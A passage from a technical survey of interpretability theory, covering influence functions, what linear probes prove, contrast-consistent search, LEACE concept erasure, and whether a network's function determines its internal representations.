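- at every local minimum, the example's gradient has no component in a flat direction;
- the nonzero curvatures at these minima stay above some positive limit;
- near the minima, gradient flow converges uniformly along paths of bounded length.

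Under these conditions, unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function plus a component in the flat directions, and that component may never settle. For a network trained to predict the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions hardly affected the network's outputs.

This justifies influence functions better than convexity does, but strictly speaking, the first assumption excludes ReLU networks, and many networks stop training well before they converge. The theorem also covers only a small reduction in an example's weight. In the rent model, unrolled differentiation converges to the same €250 as the influence function, so it omits the denominator too.

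### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the trained weights $w^*$ with a distribution around them, with density proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \ell_i(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Giving example $j$ more weight makes weights with a high $\ell_j$ less likely. The average of any output $\phi$ then changes at the rate $-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_j, \phi)$, which one can estimate by sampling networks near $w^*$ and recording both quantities.

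In one dimension, if the total loss has curvature $c$ and $\ell_j$ and $\phi$ have slopes $g$ and $b$, the covariance formula gives $-gb/(c+\gamma)$, which is the damped influence function. The method avoids inverting the Hessian, but in a flat direction, where $c=0$, its answer becomes $-gb/\gamma$ and so depends on how tightly $\gamma$ holds the samples near $w^*$. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to choose $\gamma$.

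They tested the method by retraining a ResNet-9 on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and comparing the actual losses with those it predicted. The method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the inverse Hessian, but took about five times as long. On Pythia-14M, a small language model, it did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling. On the largest Pythia models they timed, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC. They did no retraining at that size, so the method's accuracy there is unknown.

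### Tests on language models

The evidence from language models is mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the training data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, a text-search formula based on shared words, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses on others.

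Part of the conflict arises because some benchmarks test whether a method ranks known supporting documents first, while others test whether it predicts the result of retraining. If a thousand documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may barely change the prediction. An exact leave-one-out score would then be close to zero for each document, while a text search would correctly list them all as support.

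A training example may also get a high influence score because of the wrong property. For a query about the capital of France, for example, documents that merely discuss France might score highly. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not explicitly check whether high-scoring examples had the property that mattered for the model's behaviour.

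## What does a successful linear probe prove?

A successful linear probe doesn't prove that the network uses the property being probed. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature. Success also doesn't prove that the network learned to represent the property during training, because probes often succeed on networks with random weights. A failed probe proves little either, because a layer in superposition may hold a feature that no linear map can read.

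### Why probes succeed on random networks

Suppose a layer has $d$ neurons, each computing $\psi_\omega(x)/\sqrt d$ with its own random parameters $\omega$. A property $z$ lies in the function space of the layer's kernel if it is a weighted average over all possible neurons:

$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)], \qquad \mathbb{E}_\omega[\beta(\omega)^2] \le R^2.$$

Roughly speaking, $R$ is small for properties that vary smoothly with the input and large for those that change abruptly. Kutluozen and colleagues use classical results on random features to show that, if $|\psi_\omega(x)|$ never exceeds $K$, a layer of width

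$$d \ge \frac{M K^2 R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

is enough to read $M$ such properties. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random neurons, some linear map reads all of them with a total mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$. The proof builds the map directly:

1. Give neuron $i$ the readout weight $\beta(\omega_i)/\sqrt d$. The output is then the average of $d$ independent terms $\beta(\omega_i)\psi_{\omega_i}(x)$, each with mean $z(x)$.
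2. The mean squared error of such an average is at most $K^2R^2/d$, or $MK^2R^2/d$ for $M$ properties.
3. By Markov's inequality, the error exceeds $\epsilon$ with probability at most $MK^2R^2/(d\epsilon)$.

For one property with $K = 1$, $R = 2$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 8,000 neurons. Markov's inequality is crude, so fewer neurons are usually enough. The proposition guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and finding it by training a probe still requires enough labelled examples.

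Kutluozen and colleagues tested this in a simulation by passing two hidden variables through 256 fixed random cosines and then a two-layer ReLU network. They left some networks with random weights and trained others to output the two variables. At a width of about 100, probes on both kinds of network explained nearly all the variance of the hidden variables (a forward $R^2$ close to 1). Except at very small widths, probe accuracy therefore did not distinguish the trained networks from the random ones.

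### Predicting the activations from the property

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further measurements. Reverse predictivity runs the regression in the other direction, asking how much of the variance of the activations $f(x)$ a linear function of the properties explains:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \min_{W,\mu}\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x) - Wz(x) - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\rVert^2}.$$

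If a layer has ten uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance and two of them are the properties, the forward $R^2$ is 1 but the reverse $R^2$ is 0.2. In the simulation, the reverse $R^2$ for random networks also levelled off near 0.2. At width 1,024, it reached 0.99 in networks trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.78 in those trained without it.

Multiplying the two property coordinates by 10 raises the reverse $R^2$ from 0.2 to $200/208 = 0.96$, even though a probe could already read them perfectly. Weight decay encourages this kind of rescaling because large activations need only small readout weights. A low reverse $R^2$ therefore shows that the properties account for little of the variance, but they may still matter to later layers.

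$r$ linearly independent properties can explain variance in at most $r$ directions, so the reverse $R^2$ cannot exceed the share of variance in the top $r$ principal components. Kutluozen and colleagues also report the reverse $R^2$ as a fraction of this maximum.

Their second diagnostic, spectral concentration, rescales those top $r$ components to equal variance and measures how much of them is a linear function of the properties. The third, out-of-distribution generalisation, tests whether a probe trained under one condition works under another. Both became less informative in very wide simulated networks. At width 1,024, random networks scored 0.71 on spectral concentration and 0.89 on generalisation, while trained networks scored about 1 on both.

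The experiment on pretrained vision models used scenes of four people and two animals, drawn in two visual styles, and probed for the 12 coordinates that give their positions. The table compares DINOv3-B/16, a Meta image model trained without labels, with a randomly initialised copy and with the images themselves at low resolution.

| Representation | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation in the other style |
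|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, pretrained | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| DINOv3, random weights | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Raw pixels, 32×32 | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 | – | – |

Kutluozen and colleagues found that all six pretrained transformers they tested had a higher reverse $R^2$ than their random copies, by 0.145 to 0.235. On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, two pretrained models reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, compared with 7% to 11% for random ones. The researchers conclude that pretraining adds structure aligned with the properties, but that these models are far from being linear maps of those properties.

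The comparison with random weights supports the first half of that conclusion, but the pixel row makes the result less impressive. A linear probe finds the positions better from the pixels than from DINOv3, and the positions account for a larger share of the ceiling for pixels than of the ceiling for DINOv3. A high score also doesn't prove that a network has learned anything, because random networks can score higher than pretrained ones on simple images. On dSprites, which shows one plain shape per image, random DINOv3 had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.61 and the pretrained model only 0.09. This is because the random network stays close to its input, where position and size explain much of what changes.

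The random baseline also depends on how one fits the probe. Random DINOv3 had a forward $R^2$ of 0.33 when Kutluozen and colleagues used a fixed regularisation penalty, but 0.66 when they chose the penalty by cross-validation. The random model's activations vary much less than the pretrained model's, so the same penalty restricts its probe more.

### Random layers make combinations readable

Random layers also let a linear probe read new properties that it could not read from the previous layer. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) consider inputs with $M$ features that are each on or off, with at most $k$ on at once. They prove that a single layer of ReLU neurons with random Gaussian weights and no biases very probably makes the AND of every pair of features readable to within $\varepsilon$. For fixed $k$, the width needed is of order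 $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

A linear probe can read "A and B" by adding the activations of neurons whose weights from A and B have the same sign and subtracting the activations of the others. If only A is on, the sign of B's weight doesn't affect the activations, so the two groups cancel on average. If both are on, their weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second. With unit-variance weights and no other features on, the average activation is then 0.80 in the first group and 0.33 in the second. Scaled so that this difference becomes 1, the readout has a standard deviation of about $4.2/\sqrt d$, or 0.04 with $d = 10{,}000$ neurons. The same method gives a readout for each of the 499,500 pairs of a thousand features.

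The proof sketch sets this scale for a fixed number of active features. If four other features are active as well, the same readout returns about 0.47 instead of 1.

Nobody trained this layer to compute ANDs, and later layers need not use them. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why probes on language models can read the exclusive or (XOR) of arbitrary pairs of concepts, an observation they credit to Marks. A probe that can read A, B and their AND can also read their XOR, because the XOR equals $A + B - 2AB$. Finding a direction for "French and about tennis" is therefore weak evidence that a model uses that combination.

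Perfect classification is also weaker than accurate reading. If a linear map gives estimates $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ of two features, each to within $\varepsilon$, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A + \hat B - 1)$ computes their AND to within $2\varepsilon$. But a classifier can be perfect even when the gap between its classes is arbitrarily small. Hänni and colleagues prove that in some such cases no further ReLU layer makes the AND linearly separable.

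Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, ask how wide a random layer must be to separate two classes of data. Each class fills an $r$-dimensional subspace, a simplified model of image classes, and the neurons compute $(w_i\cdot x)^2$ with Gaussian weights. If the smallest angle between the subspaces is $\theta$, a width of order

$$\frac{r^3}{\sin^2\theta}\log\frac r\delta$$

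is enough with probability $1-\delta$. Earlier results covered arbitrary data and ReLU neurons, but needed a width exponential in $r$ here.

Squaring the neurons makes separation possible. A subspace contains $-x$ whenever it contains $x$, so no linear classifier can separate the raw data. But a weighted sum of squared neurons is a quadratic form $x^\top Qx$ with $Q = \sum_i v_iw_iw_i^\top$. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ project onto the two subspaces, the form with $Q = P_1 - P_2$ is positive on the first and negative on the second.

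Counting dimensions gives an even smaller width for this setting. The two subspaces together span $2r$ dimensions, and a symmetric $2r \times 2r$ matrix has $r(2r+1)$ free entries. That many random neurons can therefore almost surely produce the required $Q$, whatever the angle, although the readout may need very large weights. For $r = 10$, this is 210 neurons. Xu and colleagues found similar widths for ReLU and squared neurons in experiments, so width alone may explain why classes become separable in an early layer.

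### Searching for knowledge without labels

An ordinary probe needs labels, which are hard to get if the question is what a model knows and people don't. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method by Burns and colleagues, tries to do without them. It turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, $x^+$ ending in "yes" and $x^-$ ending in "no", and normalises the activations of each group separately. It then trains a probe $p$ to minimise

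$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term penalises the probe when the probabilities it gives a statement and its negation don't add up to 1, and the second penalises it for giving every statement a probability of 0.5. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than knowledge would meet these conditions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can have zero loss while tracking any binary feature of the questions. For example, let $h$ be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest, and set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The first term of the loss is zero because the two outputs add up to 1, and the second is zero because one of the outputs is 0. The paper also proves that, for a symmetric version of the loss, any probe can be changed to give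 any chosen set of answers without changing its loss. This is done by replacing $p$ with $1-p$ on both texts of each question whose answer should change.

CCS searches only over probes that apply a sigmoid to a linear function of the activations, and such probes may be unable to count letters. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their theorems do not show that the arbitrary probes are expressible or that training would find them. A linear probe can usually fit almost any labelling when there are fewer activation vectors than dimensions, so the restriction to linear probes then excludes few labellings. With many more vectors than dimensions, it excludes nearly all of them. The theorems therefore refute the argument that a low loss identifies knowledge, but CCS could still find knowledge in practice for some other reason.

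Their experiments show that it often doesn't. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained probes on activations from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at classifying the sentiment of the reviews fell to chance. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review.

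These results fit the analysis of random layers. The added word appears in both texts of a pair, so a probe with low loss must output 1 for "positive" with "Shed" and for "negative" with "Banana", and 0 for the other two pairings. This is an XOR of two words in the prompt. If the activations were only the sum of a direction for each word, no linear probe could compute this XOR. Chinchilla's activations must therefore contain combinations of the two words, whether or not the model uses them.

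The added words had less effect on an instruction-tuned version of T5, another language model, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes followed it. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the correct answers were still linearly readable, but the unsupervised methods found something more prominent. CCS also agreed with principal component analysis, which ignores the consistency conditions, more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

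### When is a concept impossible to read linearly?

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact condition under which no linear probe can read a concept from a model's activations. Let $x$ be the activations and $z$ a class label, such as the part of speech of a word. Every class has the same mean activation if and only if no linear predictor of $z$ from $x$ beats the best constant guess under any loss that is convex in the prediction. Having equal class means is equivalent to zero covariance between $x$ and $z$.

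If the class means are equal, then for any linear predictor, some constant guess does at least as well under a convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each prediction with the average prediction for its class cannot increase the loss. Because the predictor is linear, this average is its prediction at the class mean, which is the same for every class.

The converse holds for logistic regression with two classes, coded $z = 0$ and $z = 1$. At the best constant guess $p = \mathbb{E}[z]$, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is $\mathbb{E}[(p-z)x] = -\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)$. If the covariance is not zero, a small step in the weights against the gradient lowers the loss.

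The method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the covariance zero with the smallest possible change to the activations. With two classes, activation mean $\mu$, covariance $\Sigma$ and $c = \mathrm{Cov}(x,z)$, its formula becomes

$$r(x) = x - \frac{c\,c^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c}.$$

In the earlier example with a suppressor variable, only $x_1$ covaries with the class. LEACE replaces $x_1$ with $0.8x_2$, the best linear prediction of $x_1$ from $x_2$. The average squared change is 1.36. Setting $x_1$ to zero would also erase the class, but the average squared change would be 2.

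After LEACE erases a concept, a nonlinear classifier may still recover it completely. Suppose one class always has $x = 0$ and the other has $x = 1$ or $x = -1$ equally often. The class means are equal, so LEACE changes nothing, but two ReLU neurons can compute $|x|$, which separates the classes perfectly. *LEACE* conjectures that no eraser can stop every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

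### Deleting the direction a probe found

Before LEACE, a common way to remove a concept was iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains a probe for the concept, projects the activations onto the directions the probe doesn't use, and repeats. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that the probe can use other features even when the concept's own features would give 100% accuracy. This happens because maximum-margin training favors a wider gap between the classes, and the other features can widen it.

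The four groups of points below illustrate their result. The first coordinate holds the concept and the second holds the task, and the two agree 80% of the time.

| Concept, task | Share | Activation | After one INLP step | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 40% | $(1, 1)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(-0.4, 0.4)$ |
| +, − | 10% | $(3, -1)$ | $(2, -2)$ | $(1.6, -1.6)$ |
| −, + | 10% | $(-3, 1)$ | $(-2, 2)$ | $(-1.6, 1.6)$ |
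| −, − | 40% | $(-1, -1)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(0.4, -0.4)$ |

The first coordinate alone separates the concept with a margin of 1, but the direction $(1,1)$ has a margin of $\sqrt2$, so the probe gives the task as much weight as the concept. Projecting this direction away moves 80% of the points to zero, where a task classifier that reads only the second coordinate can't tell them apart. The concept is still partly readable, but a second projection deletes everything.

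LEACE does better here, since it preserves the sign of the task coordinate for every point. But the sign of the second coordinate still predicts the concept with 80% accuracy. The theorem allows this because it covers convex losses, and accuracy is not one. *LEACE*'s abstract says the method stops all linear classifiers from detecting the concept, which is too strong. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks one class above the other. It also distinguishes erasure over the whole dataset from erasure within each task group. In our example, points with a positive task label now have a second coordinate of either 0.4 or 1.6, which reveals the concept perfectly.

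Kumar and colleagues want to remove features that the concept causes and leave correlated task features alone, whereas *LEACE* is meant to remove linear predictability of the concept, whatever its cause. If the task predicts the concept, the task features also carry information about the concept, so a method generally cannot achieve both aims.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on task classifiers that could not have learned to use the concept, because it never varied in their training data. In a synthetic text task, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of correlation between concept and task. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, it fell to chance at every level except zero. Stopping early was no safer, because in the synthetic task with 80% agreement between concept and task, changing the concept already moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points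 by the time accuracy began to drop.

This undermines amnesic probing, which removes a concept and treats a drop in performance as evidence that the model used it. *LEACE* repeated such an experiment for parts of speech in BERT. INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, whereas LEACE removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11. Probes decode parts of speech best in earlier layers, which is another mismatch between where a concept can be decoded and where the model uses it.

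*LEACE* also erased parts of speech from the input of every layer in larger language models. LLaMA-30B's loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while erasing random directions instead left it at 0.62. Pythia-12B's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20. But a predictor that used only token frequencies would score 2.66 without any information about parts of speech, so at least some of Pythia's loss must come from other damage, such as activations unlike any that occurred in training.

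## Does a network's function determine its internal representation?

Networks that compute the same function can have different hidden activations, even if the networks are linear. A direction that a probe finds in one network's activations may therefore not be informative about the others, and researchers cannot always tell whether two networks do the same thing by comparing their hidden layers.

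### Rescaling a hidden layer

Take a two-layer linear network with output $W_2W_1x$ and any invertible matrix $G$. Replace the weights with $GW_1$ and $W_2G^{-1}$. The output is

$$W_2G^{-1}\,GW_1x = W_2W_1x,$$

so the function is the same for every input, but the hidden activations are now $GW_1x$.

Suppose both weight matrices are the $2\times2$ identity and $G = \mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$. The hidden activations for the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ start out perpendicular, with a cosine of 0. Multiplying them by $G$ gives $(10, 0.1)$ and $(10, -0.1)$, which have a cosine of 0.9998. The activations for $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ also start out perpendicular, but become almost opposite.

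Two popular measures compare networks through such similarities. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs, does the same for the other network, and correlates the two lists. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the same inner products after centring. Suppose the hidden layers are $Ax$ and $Bx$, and the inputs are independent draws with mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates of unit variance. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that with many inputs both measures approach

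$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(A^\top A\,B^\top B)}{\lVert A^\top A\rVert\,\lVert B^\top B\rVert}.$$

This is 0.71 for the network above and its rescaled copy, and 0.0002 for two copies rescaled by $\mathrm{diag}(10, 0.1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.1, 10)$, although both copies compute the identity.

Linear regression predicts each of these hidden layers perfectly from the other because $G$ has an inverse, so an unregularised probe can read the same properties from both. A fixed penalty on squared weights prevents this, because reading the second coordinate now takes a weight of 10 instead of 1, which makes the penalty term a hundred times larger.

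### Which solutions leave the representation free?

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every pair of weight matrices that minimises the training error of a two-layer linear network whose hidden layer is at least as wide as its input or its output, and sorts these solutions into four classes. Let the columns of $X$ be the training inputs, so that $H = W_1X$ contains the hidden activations and $H^\top H$ contains their inner products.

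| Class | What it minimises, besides training error | $H^\top H$ |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost free |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$ | Almost free |
| Minimum representation norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | Fixed by the training data |

In the first two classes, the hidden layer only has to keep the information needed to compute the output. It may also carry irrelevant information about the inputs, as long as the readout ignores or cancels it. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learns where 16 items belong in a hierarchy (a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable). They chose weights that solve the task perfectly but make the hidden activations for the 16 items trace the outline of an elephant.

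The minimum-norm classes rule this out. In the example above, the identity weights have a total squared norm of 4 and the rescaled weights have one of 200. In general, setting the gradient of the weight norm to zero under the constraint gives $W_2^\top W_2 = W_1W_1^\top$. If the least-squares map has singular value decomposition $USV^\top$, the solutions are

$$W_1 = R\sqrt S\,V^\top, \qquad W_2 = U\sqrt S\,R^\top,$$

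where $R$ has orthonormal columns and is otherwise arbitrary. It cancels in $H^\top H = X^\top VSV^\top X$, so the similarities are unique. But $R$ still mixes the neurons in an arbitrary way, so even here the function does not determine what any single neuron responds to.

Networks with the same hidden representation can also compute different functions, because one can keep $W_1$ and change $W_2$. Requiring minimum-norm weights doesn't prevent this, because the formula for $H^\top H$ does not contain $U$. For example, the minimum-norm networks that compute $x$ and $-x$ can have identical hidden layers.

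*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This seems to contradict the conclusion above only because the paper defines functional similarity as two representations preserving the same information about a task, rather than the networks producing the same outputs.

To see the effect on standard comparisons, Braun and colleagues let small networks drift at random among perfect solutions of a regression task. RSA scores involving least-squares solutions fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between minimum-norm solutions stayed constant, but the two minimum-norm classes did not match perfectly even when they computed the same function. How well linear regression predicted one hidden layer from another depended mainly on the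 class of solution, and only slightly on whether the functions matched. A linear decoder fitted at the start soon failed as the network drifted, although the network's outputs never changed.

### Why noise in the weights matters

Small random errors in the weights give a reason to prefer some representations over others. Add independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight of a network with $n$ outputs. The expected squared error rises by

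$$\sigma^2\left(n\,\mathbb{E}\lVert W_1x\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2\,\lVert W_2\rVert^2\right)$$

plus a term that does not depend on the weights. Noise in the readout does more damage when the activations are large, and noise in the first layer does more damage when the readout weights are large. In the two-dimensional example, the increase is $8\sigma^2$ for the identity weights and $400\sigma^2$ for the rescaled ones.

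Braun and colleagues scale the noise in the two layers so that the bracketed term becomes the quantity that minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise. Those solutions are therefore the most robust to this noise. The paper calls them task-specific because the training data alone determine their representational similarities. Noise in the inputs doesn't favour any particular representation of a function, because the error it adds is proportional to $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$, which depends only on the function. Generalisation doesn't constrain the representation either, since test error also depends only on $W_2W_1$.

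The theorem applies only at the exact optimum, and a nearly robust network's internal representation can still vary a lot. Rescaling by $\mathrm{diag}(2, 0.5)$ roughly doubles the damage from noise, to $17\sigma^2$, and lowers the CKA score against the original from 1 to 0.75.

### Does nonlinearity remove the freedom?

ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so inserting an arbitrary $G$ no longer preserves the function. Rotations that mix neurons, for example, generally change it. But $\mathrm{ReLU}(10z) = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so the example with $\mathrm{diag}(10, 0.1)$ still works. We can also preserve the function while adding neurons that the readout ignores, or duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies.

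Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, starting from small weights. They then altered one network so that its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted class for every training image stayed the same. Keeping the predicted classes is a weaker condition than keeping the function, but they also scrambled the similarities between images' hidden activations while keeping the function exactly the same, by rescaling, duplicating and adding neurons.

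The noise results also carried over. Without noise, all versions had the same test error. Under weight noise, the versions with rescaled, duplicated or ignored neurons got worse faster than the originals. Duplication did less harm because the noise partly averaged out. Ignored neurons did harm because noise gives them nonzero readout weights.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, prove how far such changes can go in networks with one hidden layer. With ReLU, the range of RSA scores that networks computing the same function can get against a reference such as brain recordings grows with width until it reaches limits that don't depend on the function. For 100 images in general position with at least 99 pixels each, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to bring the score arbitrarily close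 to 1 or −1, for any reference whose similarities are not all equal.

When the reference is another ReLU network, a network can get a high score by adding copies of the reference's neurons, giving them zero readout weights, and scaling up their incoming weights until they dominate the inner products. We wouldn't expect training to do this, so the result shows which representations are possible for a given function, not which ones researchers will typically find.

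### What weight decay and gradient noise select

Weight decay penalizes all of these constructions. A ReLU neuron's contribution depends on the product of the sizes of its incoming and outgoing weights, and for a fixed product, the sum of their squares is smallest when the two sizes are equal. Ignored neurons add to the sum of squares without affecting the output, so they disappear. Theiss and colleagues prove that at minimum weight norm, each feature contributes to the similarities in proportion to its weight in the function. The similarities are then unique if the network is wide enough to reach this minimum and the features' contributions satisfy a linear independence condition. But their analysis compares only networks related by the changes they catalogue, and they don't claim that these changes cover every way to compute the same function.

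Under weight decay, the representation also depends on how the inputs are encoded. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show this for deep linear networks. Suppose one network learns to output $x$ from $x$, and another learns to output $x$ from $\mathrm{diag}(100, 0.01)\,x$. With minimum weight norm, the second network's first layer is $\mathrm{diag}(0.1, 10)$, up to rotation, so its hidden activations are $\mathrm{diag}(10, 0.1)\,x$. Training has therefore produced the rescaled network from the start of the section.

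Gradient noise has a different effect. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a few examples, and to a first approximation this adds a penalty on the average squared gradient of single examples. Ziyin and Chuang study the networks that minimise this penalty among those with the lowest loss. They prove that any hidden layer of one such network matches any hidden layer of another, up to rotation and scale, even if the networks differ in depth, width and input encoding. Most networks with the lowest loss do not have this property.

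In a two-layer network, for example, if the remaining error $e$ is random label noise, the squared size of the gradient is $\lVert e\rVert^2\lVert W_1x\rVert^2$ for $W_2$ and $\lVert W_2^\top e\rVert^2\lVert x\rVert^2$ for $W_1$. When the noise has equal variance in every output, the average of the sum of these two terms is the same expression as the damage from weight noise above. SGD then favours the networks that are most robust to errors in their weights. An earlier paper, *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024), proved that gradient noise moves the weights along such function-preserving directions towards a unique point that doesn't depend on where training started.

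*Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) reports the predicted match between every pair of layers in two six-layer networks trained separately on randomly transformed MNIST images. But Ziyin and Chuang list several conditions that break it:

- weight decay, which favours a different balance between layers;
- training with steps so small that the noise vanishes, which preserves $W_2^\top W_2 - W_1W_1^\top$ from the initial weights;
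- different encodings of the labels, even invertible ones;
- errors that depend on the input.

The last condition alone excludes language models, since the next word is much harder to predict after some texts than after others. Ziyin and Chuang cite a CKA score of about 0.2 for real models, where a perfect match would be 1. Training therefore removes some of the freedom, but there is no proof that it leaves large networks with one representation per function. (How training aligns weights with useful features is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

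### The last layer of a language model

For one layer, the function does determine the representation up to an invertible matrix. A language model gives word $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$, where $f(x)$ is the final hidden vector and $g(y)$ is a vector for the word. For any reference word $y_0$,

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big).$$

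If $d$ of the differences $g(y) - g(y_0)$ are linearly independent, we can recover $f(x)$ from these log ratios by solving a linear system. Two models with identical probabilities therefore have final vectors related by a linear map, which is invertible if the final vectors also span the whole space. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) note in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 easily has enough tokens for $d$ independent differences, since it has about 50,000 tokens and its width $d$ is in the thousands at most.

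They also prove that the result no longer holds when the probabilities are only nearly identical. KL divergence, the usual measure of closeness, hardly changes when the probabilities of very unlikely words differ, but the log ratios of those probabilities still help determine $f(x)$. One can build a second model by rearranging the clusters of final vectors together with their word vectors, so that no linear map relates the two models. As both models are made more confident, the KL divergence shrinks to zero while the final vectors stay just as different. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar mismatch between image classifiers that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10. In synthetic tests, wider networks had more similar representations.

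### Identical features in superposition

Two networks may also represent the same features and still look different because they pack them differently. Liu and colleagues assume that both hidden layers have the form $Az$, with the same $M$ feature values but different directions. If the entries of the two matrices are independent Gaussian draws, the expected RSA or CKA score is about

$$\frac{d}{d+M+1}.$$

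With 1,000 features and a width of 100, this is 0.09. Linear regression helped with $G$, but it doesn't help here because each network discards 900 of the 1,000 dimensions, and the two networks discard different ones. A regression from one layer to the other therefore explains only about a tenth of the variance. If few enough features are active at once, a nonlinear decoder can still recover all of them from either layer.

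The scores can rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. By the same calculation, two networks of width 200 that share 70% of their 1,000 features score about 0.12, higher than the 0.09 for two networks of width 100 that share all of them. Liu and colleagues observed such reversals in simulations.

The derivation assumes that features have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation, and that the two networks' directions are unrelated. The simulated features were never negative, so their mean was not exactly zero, but the predictions still fitted closely. The assumption of unrelated directions is more serious, because networks with similar architectures and data may learn similar directions. Features in real data are usually correlated, which could also change the scores.

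If superposition lowers the scores, recovering the features first should raise them. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) found that it typically does in toy models, in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. Liu and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders on simulated data with 1,024 features. Autoencoders trained with access to the true features recovered them well enough to predict the other network's activations almost perfectly, until the layer became too narrow. Those trained on activations alone did somewhat worse, but far better than regression on the raw activations.

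The test on real networks is less convincing. Liu and colleagues compared layers of DINO and CLIP, two kinds of pretrained image model. In most of 1,260 comparisons, one model's autoencoder features predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. However, they trained the autoencoders jointly, with a loss that rewarded reconstructing each model's activations from the other's, and the features had twice as many dimensions as the activations. This setup should improve prediction on new images even without superposition. A stronger test would train each autoencoder on one model alone before comparing the features, and would use a pair of randomly initialised networks as a baseline.

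## Does training provably align neurons and weights with the relevant features?

Many sets of weights compute the same function, but which ones training produces is not arbitrary. In the kernel regime, training barely changes the hidden weights. In the feature-learning regime, even a single gradient step provably turns first-layer weights towards the input directions that the target depends on. Results about individual neurons need stronger assumptions, and some of these results predict neurons that mix unrelated features.

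### A layer as a moving distribution

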